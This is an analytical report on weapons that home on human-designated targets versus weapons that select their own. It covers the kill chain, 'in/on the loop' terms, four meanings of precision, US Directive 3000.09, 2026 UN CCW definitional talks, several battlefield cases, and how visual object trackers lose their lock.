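# Weapons that home in on targets a person has chosen, and whether they make strikes more precise

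## Choosing a target, homing on it, and what "precision" can mean

A homing weapon uses its own sensor to steer toward its target, so nobody has to fly or aim it over the last stretch. Militaries have used such weapons since the Second World War. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) begins its history with the German Zaunkönig torpedo, which ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones and turned toward the noise of a ship's propeller. The submarine's crew had already found the ship and decided to sink it, and the microphones corrected their aim. With later homing missiles, a person still designates a target, which means picking out a particular object or place to attack, and the weapon does the last of the steering, known as terminal guidance.

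Some other guided weapons go to a place instead. A satellite-guided bomb flies to a set of coordinates, and if the truck has driven off, the bomb hits the ground where the truck stood.

The war in Ukraine has put homing into very small and cheap weapons. An FPV (first-person-view) drone carries a camera and an explosive charge. Its pilot uses the video to fly it into the target, and the drone is usually lost in the strike. Some of these drones now carry software that takes over the final approach, a feature that reports from Ukraine call last-mile guidance. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and drone makers, reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds.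 The share has presumably risen since, as 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from August, describes growing use of drones that finish a strike after jamming has cut them off from the operator.

Other weapons go beyond homing and select which object to attack after they are activated, without a person designating it. The two kinds can look identical in the last seconds of flight, but they differ earlier, in whether a person or the weapon selected the target.

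### One strike, step by step

American doctrine divides an attack on a newly detected target into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018) places identification in the second step and the decision to attack in the fourth, after staff have checked the target against the law of war and the rules of engagement and estimated the damage to anything nearby. Homing happens entirely within the fifth step. The table below divides the same sequence into smaller steps and shows who or what carries them out in each of three cases.

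| Step | Drone flown by hand | Weapon homing on a designated target | Weapon that selects its own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | People, using cameras and other sensors | People, sometimes with software that flags objects | The weapon's sensor, within an area that people set |
| Identify | Pilot or observer | Pilot or observer, sometimes prompted by software | The weapon's software, by matching a class of object |
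| Decide | Commander or pilot | Commander or pilot | People decide to send the weapon; the weapon decides which object |
| Designate | Pilot, by flying at the object | A person, by marking the object or aiming the weapon at it | Nobody |
| Launch | Crew | Crew | Crew |
| Approach | Pilot | Pilot or autopilot | Weapon |
| Lock | No lock | Tracker, on the designated object | Tracker, on the object the weapon selected |
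| Home | Pilot steers | Weapon steers | Weapon steers |
| Hit | Pilot's last correction decides | Weapon's last correction decides | Weapon's last correction decides |
| Assess | People, usually through another sensor | People, usually through another sensor | People, if anyone is watching |

The order of designation and launch varies more than a table suggests. A drone crew often launches first and designates the target later, once the pilot has it on screen.

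Suppose a reconnaissance drone finds a supply truck parked by a tree line, someone watching the video identifies it as military, and a commander decides to attack. The pilot of a hand-flown FPV drone then flies it to the area, finds the truck again through the drone's camera, and keeps it in view until impact. Problems tend to arise near the end of the flight. CSIS lists a video delay of two or three seconds, jammers that protect valuable equipment over the last few hundred metres, and hills or buildings that block the radio signal. These problems are all worse if the truck is moving.

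Homing doesn't have to change the early part of a drone strike. With VGI-9, one of the more widely used Ukrainian systems, the pilot still flies to the area, searches for the target and confirms it by eye. The pilot then switches on the lock, in which a tracker follows one object or one patch of the image, and the drone flies the rest of the way. The pilot can still adjust the path slightly if the radio link survives. A system from another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, works in much the same way. The pilot flips a switch, a red square closes around the target, and one algorithm tracks it while another flies the drone.

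Software can also help with the earlier steps, which makes the middle column of the table harder to apply. CSIS describes recognition software that picks out vehicles from about a kilometre away. In *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, for the broadcaster Radio Svoboda, Мартищенко quotes a speaker who says the AI may already have put a box around a target you don't see at all. A pilot who accepts that box has still designated the target, but has done so by confirming a suggestion rather than by finding the target.

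The standard example for the third column is the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, meaning a weapon that circles over an area while it searches for a target. It looks for enemy radars and dives on one that fits. Its crew knows the class of target and the area, but not which radar the weapon will hit. In 2015 Scharre and Horowitz could find no other operational weapon like it. More recently, Lrytas' *Lūžio taškas karyboje* (2026), a Lithuanian report with a headline about the first soldiers killed by fully autonomous drones, quotes the manufacturer who supplied the technology as calling it a test that never went into wider use. Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) reports that a Swedish drone did so while relying on a map drawn by humans. Even in this column, then, people limit the weapon to an area or a type of object and leave the choice of the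 individual object to the machine.

### Lock, "fire and forget" and the loop

Some missiles lock before launch, so they are already following a specific object chosen by the crew when they leave. Others lock after launch, usually because the target is too far away for the sensor to detect beforehand. Such a missile flies to a chosen point, switches on its sensor and homes on whatever there meets its parameters. It carries no data on the particular aircraft or ship the crew chose. The crew can rely on it to home on that target only if no other suitable target is inside the acquisition basket, the area in which the sensor can find a target when it switches on. According to Scharre and Horowitz, this depends on procedure, with crews launching at a known target, in a known direction, and leaving the sensor little time to pick up something else.

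An FPV drone with a lock function also locks on after launch, but its pilot can be looking at the target when it does. The timing of the lock alone therefore doesn't show how well a person knew what the weapon would hit.

"Fire and forget" describes a weapon that nobody can recall or redirect after launch. Lipton (2023), in *The New York Times*, quotes Scharre comparing a homing missile to "an attack dog sent by police to run down a suspect". Scharre and Horowitz point out that weapons like this existed long before electronics, since nobody could call back a slingstone. Crews can now redirect some modern weapons in flight, including recent Tomahawk cruise missiles.

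People often sort all these weapons by where the human stands in relation to "the loop", meaning the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives the phrases in their plain sense:

- **In the loop:** the weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen.
- **On the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets, while a person watches and can stop it.
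- **Out of the loop:** the weapon selects and engages targets, and no person needs to intervene after activation.

Ship and land-based missile defences are the usual example of the middle category. By Scharre and Horowitz's count, at least 30 countries had or were developing supervised defences of this general kind. Under these labels, a fire-and-forget missile counts as "in the loop" because a person chose its target, even though nobody can stop it after launch. The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) likewise classes it as semi-autonomous.

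People also use the labels differently. *Principles into Practice* explains that, for one American air-to-air missile, the human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, but out of it if the loop means the guidance to the target. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, makes the same point with adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving the car but only on the loop of keeping distance. CSIS uses both senses in a single study, describing Ukrainian practice as human-in-the-loop and then a locked drone as proceeding without a human in the loop, and both descriptions are true of the same drone. Asking who picked out the object and whether anyone could still stop the attack is more informative than asking about the loop.

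### Four meanings of "precision"

**Miss distance** is how far from the aim point a weapon lands. The usual measure is circular error probable (CEP), the radius around the aim point within which half of the weapons land. Even with this measure, the word "precision" is used inconsistently. RTÉ reports that the US Air Force Weapons School calls a weapon "precision" if its CEP is within three metres and "accurate" if it is within ten. Schmitt (2005), in *Precision attack and international humanitarian law*, gives a CEP of about 20 feet, or six metres, for the JDAM, so the satellite-guided bomb that did much to make precision bombing cheap was accurate but not precise by those thresholds.

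CEP also leaves out errors in the aim point. If the coordinates are 100 metres off, a bomb that hits them exactly still lands 100 metres from the target. The *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) calls this target location error and counts it as part of the strike's total error. A weapon that homes on the target can correct for some of this error if the target is within its sensor's range.

**Hit rate** is hits divided by launches, so it depends on what counts as a hit and what counts as a launch. Ukrainian operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed about 10 to 15 percent of the time. The meaning of that figure depends on whether drones lost to jamming on the way count as launches or the count begins at the final approach. A high hit rate also doesn't guarantee a small miss distance. CSIS reports that Ukrainian homing drones work within what operators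 call a "reasonable impact radius," meaning the drone will probably hit the tank, though not necessarily where the tank is weakest.

**Right-target rate** is the share of hits that fall on what the commander meant to attack and was entitled to attack. Military lawyers tend to treat this as central to the meaning of "precision". *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Markham and Schmitt, 2013) describes precision as "hitting the right target in the right way", with accuracy as only one part of it. Its example is two American air attacks on Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan. The missiles landed exactly where the crews had aimed them, but the warehouses had been misidentified. Schmitt also blames poor communication between coalition forces afterwards.

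The words "entitled to" also matter. The Conversation's *Modern warfare precision missiles will not stop civilian deaths* cites Amnesty International's reporting on Russian air attacks that hit six Syrian hospitals or medical facilities in three months, killing or injuring dozens of civilians. The article treats the direct hits as evidence that the aircraft and weapons worked well, and describes the attacks as deliberate targeting of civilians. If that is right, better guidance would have made the attacks more harmful.

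**Civilian harm** is the number of civilians killed or injured, along with damage to their homes and other property. It overlaps with the right-target rate, but a drone can hit the correct truck while a family is walking past, and a bomb can hit the wrong building when it is empty. Civilian harm also depends on the size of the explosion and on where and when the strike happens, none of which CEP measures.

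The four measures can give very different results for the same strike. In a hypothetical example, an observer reports five military supply trucks on a road, but only the lead truck belongs to the enemy army. The other four vehicles are carrying families out of a town. A commander orders an attack, and pilots mark one vehicle for each of five homing drones. All five locks hold, and every drone hits within half a metre of its marked point. Miss distance is excellent and the hit rate is 100 percent, but the right-target rate is one in five and nine civilians die.

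Suppose the same pilots had flown by hand, with the same false report and a hit rate of 20 percent. The expected number of hits on wrong targets is

wrong hits = launches × hit rate × (1 − right-target rate)

which gives 5 × 1.0 × 0.8 = 4 for the homing drones and 5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.8 for the hand-flown ones. Clumsiness would have spared most of the families. It would also have spared the real truck four times out of five, and the ratio of wrong hits to right ones is four to one either way. If the unit had kept launching until all five vehicles burned, the hand-flown drones would have hit the same four wrong vehicles and merely used up more drones. So a better hit rate has no fixed effect on civilians. It depends on whether units respond by launching less or by hitting more, and on whether homing changes the right-target rate at all.

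### Compared with what?

Whether homing on a designated target improves precision in any of the four senses depends on the baseline, and the people who argue about these weapons use different ones. When Scharre and Horowitz write that guided weapons have given humans more control over force, they are comparing them with carpet-bombing whole cities. Compared with unguided fire, a smaller miss distance should mean fewer stray explosions among bystanders, so improving precision in the first sense should fairly directly improve it in the fourth.

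The Ukrainian claims mostly compare homing with a pilot flying by hand, which is a harder comparison for the right-target rate. A pilot with a working video link can see a child step out from behind the target truck and steer away, but can no longer do so once a homing drone has locked on and lost its link. But a pilot flying by hand whose picture freezes 200 metres out cannot control what the drone hits, if it hits anything.

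The remaining baseline is a weapon that selects its own targets. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) objects to weapons that choose and engage targets from sensor processing instead of human input. A weapon that homes on a designated target keeps that input, at least at the moment of designation. Claims about benefits often treat the two kinds of weapon together. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper which argues that automated identification, tracking, selection and engagement can let weapons strike more accurately and with less risk to civilians. With a homing weapon, a person identifies and selects the target, and the weapon then tracks and engages it. Evidence that a machine tracks and engages well is very weak evidence that it can identify and select targets well.

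## Where homing on a chosen target ends and selecting one begins

The US military has had to put this distinction into a written rule because how much scrutiny a new weapon gets depends on it. The Department of Defense first issued the rule, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and replaced it with a new version in 2023. People well outside the Pentagon now use the directive's vocabulary. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, cites the February 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons as an example.

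### What the US directive counts as selecting

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can select its own targets and attack them with no more input from an operator. Some autonomous weapons are "operator-supervised", meaning a person can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. These weapons still select their own targets, and the attack goes ahead unless the supervisor intervenes.

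A semi-autonomous weapon is one "intended to only engage" targets that an operator has selected. As long as the operator keeps control over which targets to select, the weapon's software may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, choose when to fire and home in on the target.

The directive defines target selection as the identification of a target, or of a specific group of targets, "for engagement", so software can identify a potential target without selecting it. Software that labels a shape on the screen as a truck has selected the truck only if the attack then goes ahead based on that label.

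An operator may also select a specific target group. The directive's examples are a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla. A general class or model of target doesn't count, so "those five tanks by the bridge" would qualify but "any tank of that model" would not.

The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so one weapon could meet both definitions. Just Security's summary replaces "is intended to" with "can", which makes the distinction look purely technical, although the article later argues that a military's choices matter as much as the engineering.

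The system exists to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend as targets, and collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. That covers much of what the right-target rate and civilian harm measure, but it is unclear whether it covers strikes on misidentified targets. The crews who hit the Red Cross warehouses in Afghanistan meant to hit those buildings, but believed they were enemy stores. If "intended" refers to the building a crew aims at, rather than what the crew believes it to be, those strikes were not unintended engagements, and a military could report very few of them and still have a poor right-target rate.

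The directive doesn't cover unguided munitions, mines or munitions that an operator guides manually. An FPV drone flown by hand all the way to its target presumably belongs in the last group. If the drone had a lock function, the directive would cover it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

### A missile that is semi-autonomous by procedure

Missiles that lock on after launch are harder to classify, because they can't distinguish the chosen ship from a similar one nearby. They still count as semi-autonomous under the directive if their crews rely on tactics and procedures to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the area the sensor can search when it switches on.

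Whether a missile counts as semi-autonomous therefore depends on both the missile and how a crew uses it. If a crew fires the same missile into a busy strait because someone has reported a warship there, the missile's sensor selects which ship to attack. The directive bars commanders from using a semi-autonomous weapon this way without specific approval.

Some simple geometry shows why procedure matters so much. If nobody has seen a ship since the crew fixed its position, and nobody knows its heading, the ship could be anywhere in a circle with an area of

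area = π × (speed × time since last sighting)²

A ship moving at 30 knots can travel 4.6 kilometres in five minutes, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 67 square kilometres. After ten minutes the circle covers about 270 square kilometres. Doubling the delay quadruples the area and, if other ships of the same kind are spread evenly over the sea, the number of them that the missile might find there. Crews can shrink the circle by launching from closer or by sending the missile an updated position, and knowing the ship's heading rules out most of the circle.

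The directive does not specify how likely it must be that the basket holds only the chosen target. Two crews could both follow their procedures, one with a 99 percent chance that the basket holds only the chosen ship and the other with a 70 percent chance because the sea is crowded. Both missiles would count as semi-autonomous, though the second would be much more likely to hit the wrong ship.

### What the label decides

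An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it goes into service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. Among other things, the officials check that the weapon's design and intended use account for risks to non-targets.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review if they have no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous weapons. Two groups of weapons that select their own targets are also exempt. The first is operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships, vehicles or drones and fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The second is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

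Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and lawyers still review them. The department must also document why each one qualifies for its exemption. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

A developer who can show that a weapon is semi-autonomous thus avoids two rounds of high-level approval. This is a good reason to design an operator's choice into the weapon, and perhaps also a reason to overstate how much choice the operator has. Just Security makes a similar complaint about contractors, predicting that they will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

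The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons. Just Security interprets it to mean that the US military currently authorises no offensive ones, but notes that the Pentagon has never said so directly. The text offers little support for that interpretation, because it explains how officials may approve such weapons but doesn't list what they have approved. For both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

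### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

These definitions may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary, whom it calls the Secretary of War, 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. Senator Gallego's office (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, which put the deadline at 3 September. Searches in early December found no new text, though the department may have issued one without publishing it.

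The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon where homing ends and selecting begins. Most of it is about adopting AI faster and removing "unnecessary barriers". It also states that AI can enable "precise operations that minimize harm to civilians", but it offers no evidence and doesn't distinguish weapons that home from weapons that select.

The memorandum requires the AI that the military adopts to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and to take corrective action. This could be a problem for homing weapons, because nobody can correct a homing drone that has lost its radio link. A new directive that applied the requirement to every second of a flight would restrict weapons that the 2023 text allows without senior review. Such a directive seems unlikely, given how strongly the memorandum favours speed.

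A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego warned the defense secretary in a letter that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire involving semi-autonomous weapons, autonomous weapons, and AI systems that recommend targets to people. The recommendation systems matter for the right-target rate because the directive classifies weapons, and the software that proposes a target may be separate from the weapon. If a commander approves a bad recommendation and a missile homes in perfectly on that target, the missile is still semi-autonomous. An article in Just Security argues that the update should also address AI that helps plan attacks and how narrowly an operator must define a specific target group.

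### One name for two kinds of weapon

The directive's terms line up fairly well with the "loop" phrases that the Congressional Research Service uses.

| Who selects the target | "Loop" phrase | Term in Directive 3000.09 |
|---|---|---|
| A person selects it and the weapon homes on it | In the loop | Semi-autonomous |
| The weapon selects it while a person watches and can stop the attack | On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous |
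| The weapon selects it and nobody needs to intervene | Out of the loop | Autonomous |

Just Security pairs the first two rows in roughly the same way, but a research paper posted in 2026 calls on-the-loop systems semi-autonomous, which moves the term down a row. Under the directive, a supervised weapon selects its own targets, even if having a supervisor makes it sound half autonomous. If it is built for attack, it needs the senior review that semi-autonomous weapons do not need.

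The mix-up also makes evidence about precision ambiguous. A high hit rate for "semi-autonomous drones" might show that software can follow a truck a pilot has marked, or that it can find a truck on its own while a pilot watches. From here on, "semi-autonomous" means, as it does in the directive, that a person has selected the target.

### The UN's working definition

Diplomats have been drafting their own definition under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member countries. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, described such a weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a bulletin on the talks,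 notes that the word "identify" had just returned to the draft. Some people feared that it would narrow the definition by requiring a weapon to do three things instead of two. The chair added a subparagraph to address that concern.

By the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, delegates were arguing about this subparagraph instead. Its first sentence keeps in the definition weapons for which people have set only the kind of target, and its second excludes weapons aimed at a specific target or group. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial machine-made transcript, Germany's delegate mentions worries that excluding "systems like fire-and-forget" would make the definition too narrow.

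Ireland's delegate called the second sentence a loophole, arguing that the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels, the less reliable the operator's original assessment of the target becomes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) gives an example of how this can happen in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), although it uses the example to make a different point. A civilian bus carries soldiers for a while, which makes it a military target, and then goes back to carrying civilians before the strike. A weapon that homes in on that bus hits exactly the object a person chose, perhaps with a tiny miss distance, but the bus is no longer a military target.

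Other delegates disagreed about where to put the word "specific". Bangladesh wanted the exclusion to cover a "group of specific targets" instead of the chair's "specific group of targets", a change the ICRC had suggested. Bangladesh thought the chair's wording might let a person name a group and leave the weapon to pick out individuals, whereas the new wording makes clear that a person has determined every member. Panama, Colombia and New Zealand also leaned toward the change. South Korea's delegate thought the extra "specific" was redundant before "targets" and was willing to keep the chair's wording if everyone agreed on what it meant.

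The chair kept the phrase "specific group of targets" and read out an agreed understanding of it before the group adopted the final text. In the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the chair says the phrase means a grouping, such as a particular formation, that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves. If people set only a class of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still meets the definition.

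The working definition therefore excludes weapons that home in on targets chosen by people. An FPV drone locked on to a truck that its pilot has marked is fairly clearly excluded. A missile that locks on after launch is harder to classify. The chair also stressed that the definition depends on what a system "is capable of" doing, regardless of what its designers intended, and such a missile can home in on a ship that nobody chose. But the exclusion depends on what the crew determined before a particular attack. New Zealand's delegate also found the exclusion ambiguous, and asked the group to read it narrowly and not to treat excluded weapons as exempt from other relevant safeguards.

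According to a later United Nations transcript, the group adopted its report by consensus, but it may have given up some of the safeguards to reach it. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that American and Russian diplomats heavily revised the text in the last 15 hours and deleted wording that required AI weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. In its August paper, the ICRC had listed predictability and reliability among the requirements the group must keep.

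The ICRC had also wanted the treaty's members to start negotiating binding rules in 2027. The members did not agree to this when they met in Geneva in November 2026, so the working definition remains non-binding for now. Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), and the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The members agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and experts are to report back in 2028. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes the result as a watered-down agreement that leaves open whether any future measures will be binding.

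### Cases near the line

Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. When the drones arrive, the tanks have spread out to find cover. Moving at 20 kilometres an hour, each tank could be anywhere within about 140 square kilometres. Just Security leaves open whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, and whether the commander would be responsible for an unlawful strike.

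The answer should depend on whether a person or machine has kept track of the individual tanks. If a second drone followed each of them into the trees, the commander's choice still applies to particular tanks. Otherwise the software can only search an area for tanks, as the Harpy searches for radars, and the swarm has become autonomous even if its orders still name the formation. With tanks, the right-target rate may not fall much, because a stray tank behind enemy lines is probably an enemy tank. The ICRC reasons similarly when it asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. Using the swarm this way against a scattered column of trucks would be much more dangerous for civilians.

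In Operation Spiderweb, in June 2025, Ukraine used small quadcopter drones to attack airfields deep inside Russia. According to Just Security, operators selected the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio link, and their software could identify and prioritise targets. If an operator chose a specific row of parked aircraft and the software selected which one to hit, the drone would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, because the row is a specific target group. If the software could attack any aircraft it recognised on the airfield, the drone would be autonomous. Just Security's description fits the first case better. Because parked aircraft don't scatter, the operators' choice was also less likely to become outdated than the brigade's.

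A 2021 UN report described the Libyan government's use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Just Security writes that the drones attacked without a data connection to their operators, and that some analysts therefore called them fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out the drone's precision strikes.

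The missing data connection doesn't show whether the Kargu-2 strikes were autonomous, because a Ukrainian drone that loses its link after the pilot has locked it on to a truck also attacks without one. To call the strikes autonomous, one would need to know that nobody had designated the vehicles or fighters before the connection ended. The evidence that Just Security describes doesn't establish that, and it doesn't establish STM's version either.

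The evidence about Russia's V2U drone is more about its capabilities than its use. Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition after Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Just Security adds that it can reportedly perceive, select and engage targets without an operator. If so, it is autonomous under the directive and falls within the UN's working definition. But the description comes from the intelligence service of a country at war with Russia, and even a correct description of the software wouldn't show whether a person or the software chose the target in a particular strike.

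Anduril, an American arms company, makes **Altius** drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with each other. The company has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop". In a 2023 interview, however, its chief executive said that an operator makes the final decision on whether to attack a target the drone has found. Just Security concludes that the Altius is potentially autonomous but that militaries reportedly use it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

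The American and UN definitions probably give different answers here. Under the directive, Altius can skip the senior review if nobody intends it to work in an autonomous mode. The UN chair's reading depends on capability, so it would include a drone that could carry out the whole attack alone, even if an operator approved every strike. The American approach depends on who chooses the target today, while the UN approach also covers the possibility that a commander under pressure will stop asking the operator, which might take only a change of settings.

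In the September 2026 test that Amir describes, the human-drawn map limited where the Swedish drone could attack but did not identify which object to hit. Directive 3000.09 also calls for autonomous weapons to finish their attacks within a geographic area that matches the commander's intentions, so a boundary alone doesn't make a weapon semi-autonomous.

Drawing a small enough boundary might come close to choosing a target, though. If people had checked that the mapped area contained one vehicle and nothing else the software could mistake for a target, the map would do the same job as the procedures for a missile that locks on after launch. The drone would have to find only the one vehicle a person had already chosen, whereas if the area contained two vehicles, it would have to select between them.

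## How homing works and what it should change in theory

After a person designates a target, a homing drone has to find that object in every new picture from its camera until it hits. Computer scientists call this problem generic object tracking and study it mostly for civilian uses such as driving and robotics. *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence* (Chen, 2026) describes a task in which the software receives a box around an object in the first frame of a video and has to locate that object in each later frame as it arrives. The object can be of a kind that never appeared in the software's training.

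A tracker can follow an object without identifying it. If a pilot puts the box around a bush, the tracker follows the bush. Recognising trucks and tanks is a separate task.

### Following a patch of image

In outline, the tracker and the flight software repeat a short cycle many times a second:

1. The tracker stores a description of the marked patch, such as its shapes and contrasts.
2. When the next frame arrives, it looks for the place that best matches the description, usually near the last known position.
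3. It takes the best match as the target's new position, and may adjust the description to fit the new view.
4. The flight software steers toward that position.

Trackers differ most in how they adjust their description of the target. Chen sorts them into two families. Matching trackers compare each frame with a template of the target and typically don't retrain themselves during tracking. The others keep relearning how to tell the target from its background, using their own earlier results as examples. Relearning should help a drone, because a truck looks very different from far away and from just above. But nobody checks the examples, so a tracker that gets one frame wrong may train itself on the mistake.

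All of this happens on board, so the steering corrections don't have to cross a radio link. With a two-second delay, a truck travelling at 30 kilometres an hour is about 17 metres ahead of where a pilot flying by hand sees it.

### How a lock fails

When a truck drives behind a barn, some other part of the image will still best match the tracker's description of it. Many trackers therefore compute a confidence score to judge whether the target is still visible. Chen considers these scores coarse, because they treat the target as a single box and don't show which parts are hidden. If a tree covers half the truck and the tracker keeps updating, its description of the truck will start to include parts of the tree. A pilot with working video could at least guess where a truck hidden behind a barn will come out.

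Trackers can also switch to objects that look like the target. For *SOI is the Root of All Evil* (2025), a paper on interference from similar objects, researchers masked the lookalikes around a target. Trackers that had wandered off went back to the target, then returned to the lookalike as soon as the researchers removed the mask. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (2025) describes a failure even in a tracker built to resist lookalikes. It followed a white rabbit in front of an avalanche for nearly half the video before losing it in the snow, a case the paper calls hard for people too.

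As with the swarm hunting for scattered tanks, the harm from a jump depends on what else is in view.

A lock can also drift off the target gradually, as each small error shifts the tracking box and the next search starts from the wrong place. *STORM* (2025) reports tests in which conventional trackers drifted and often couldn't recover when researchers dropped video frames and masked parts of the objects. The STORM system compares the current view with stored images of the object and restarts the search if the match stays poor, but a drone close to impact may not have time for that.

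The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) mentions combat footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked on to an armoured vehicle and then swerved into a pile of debris. The drone's tracker could have drifted off the vehicle or mistaken the debris for it.

The tracker that lost the rabbit also sometimes drifted in a milder way, spreading from the marked part of an object to a larger part of it. A drone whose tracker did this would still hit the vehicle, but not the spot its pilot chose.

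The remaining problem is that distant targets fill too few pixels. An object twice as far away looks half as wide and fills a quarter as many pixels, which gives the tracker less to match, though this improves as the drone gets closer. *MVA 2025 Small Multi-Object Tracking for Spotting Birds Challenge* (2025) describes the same difficulty with distant birds. Trackers can use motion to make up for the missing detail, but when the camera is also flying, they have to separate the camera's movement from the bird's. A Ukrainian developer cited by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 metres, which is half the range that CSIS reports. Better cameras or optimistic claims by manufacturers might explain the difference.

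The longer a lock has to last, the more chances it has to fail. Čehovin, Leonardis and Kristan (2015), in *Visual object tracking performance measures revisited*, describe a test in which a person restarts the tracker whenever it fails and counts the restarts. They turn the resulting failure rate into a chance of still tracking after a given number of frames, which falls exponentially:

chance the lock holds = e^(−failures per frame × number of frames)

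Suppose a tracker fails once per 1,000 frames on average and the camera takes 30 frames a second. The lock then lasts through a two-second approach 94 percent of the time and a ten-second approach 74 percent of the time. Real failures probably cluster around smoke, trees and crossing vehicles, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Locking early protects a drone from jamming near the target, but the tracker then starts from a smaller image and has more time to fail, and nobody can restart it once the radio link is lost.

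### The hit rate as a product

A drone has to get through several stages to hit anything, and failure at any one of them is enough to make it miss. Its hit rate is therefore a product:

hit rate = chance of arriving × chance the lock holds × chance of hitting if the lock holds

"Arriving" here means getting close enough for the pilot to see the target and lock on. For a drone flown by hand, the chance that the lock holds is replaced by the chance that the pilot keeps a usable picture and control until the end of the flight.

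The US Air Force targeting guide uses a shorter version, in which expected damage is the probability of arrival times the probability of damage. It warns planners who send several aircraft against one target to multiply these probabilities for each aircraft before combining the results. If each of two aircraft has a 50 percent chance of arriving and an 80 percent chance of destroying the target if it arrives, the pair has a 64 percent chance of success. Combining the damage probabilities first gives 48 percent, which would be correct only if the aircraft always either both arrived or both failed to arrive. Two drones facing the same jammer may come close to this, so sending a second one can help less than the guide's method predicts.

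The product says how often a drone hits the object someone designated. Whether that object was the right one is a separate factor:

right-target hits per launch = hit rate × chance that the designation was right

In the attacks on the Red Cross warehouses, the second factor failed. Homing acts on the first.

The common problems of FPV pilots affect different parts of the product:

| Problem | Drone flown by hand | Homing drone |
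|---|---|---|
| Jamming | Lowers the chances of arriving, of keeping control and of hitting | Lowers the chance of arriving; little effect after the lock |
| Signal delay | Lowers the chance of hitting, especially if the target moves | Makes a moving target harder to mark; no effect after the lock |
| Hill or building between pilot and drone | Lowers the chances of arriving, of keeping control and of hitting | Lowers the chance of arriving; little effect after the lock |
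| Lack of skill | Lowers all three chances | Lowers the chance of arriving and of placing the lock well |

Homing helps with obstacles between the pilot and the drone, but not when a barn hides the truck from the drone. All four problems can also lead a pilot to designate the wrong target. A pilot with a poor picture or little experience is more likely to mistake one vehicle for another, and a lock doesn't correct that mistake.

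An example with invented numbers shows how much homing can raise the hit rate. Suppose 85 percent of drones arrive, with or without homing. Pilots steering by hand keep control to the end in 35 percent of those flights and hit the target in half of those, so the hit rate is 0.85 × 0.35 × 0.5, or about 15 percent. With homing, the lock holds 93 percent of the time and the drone then hits 95 percent of the time, so the hit rate is about 75 percent. If jamming along the route let only half the drones arrive, the hit rate with homing would fall to about 44 percent.

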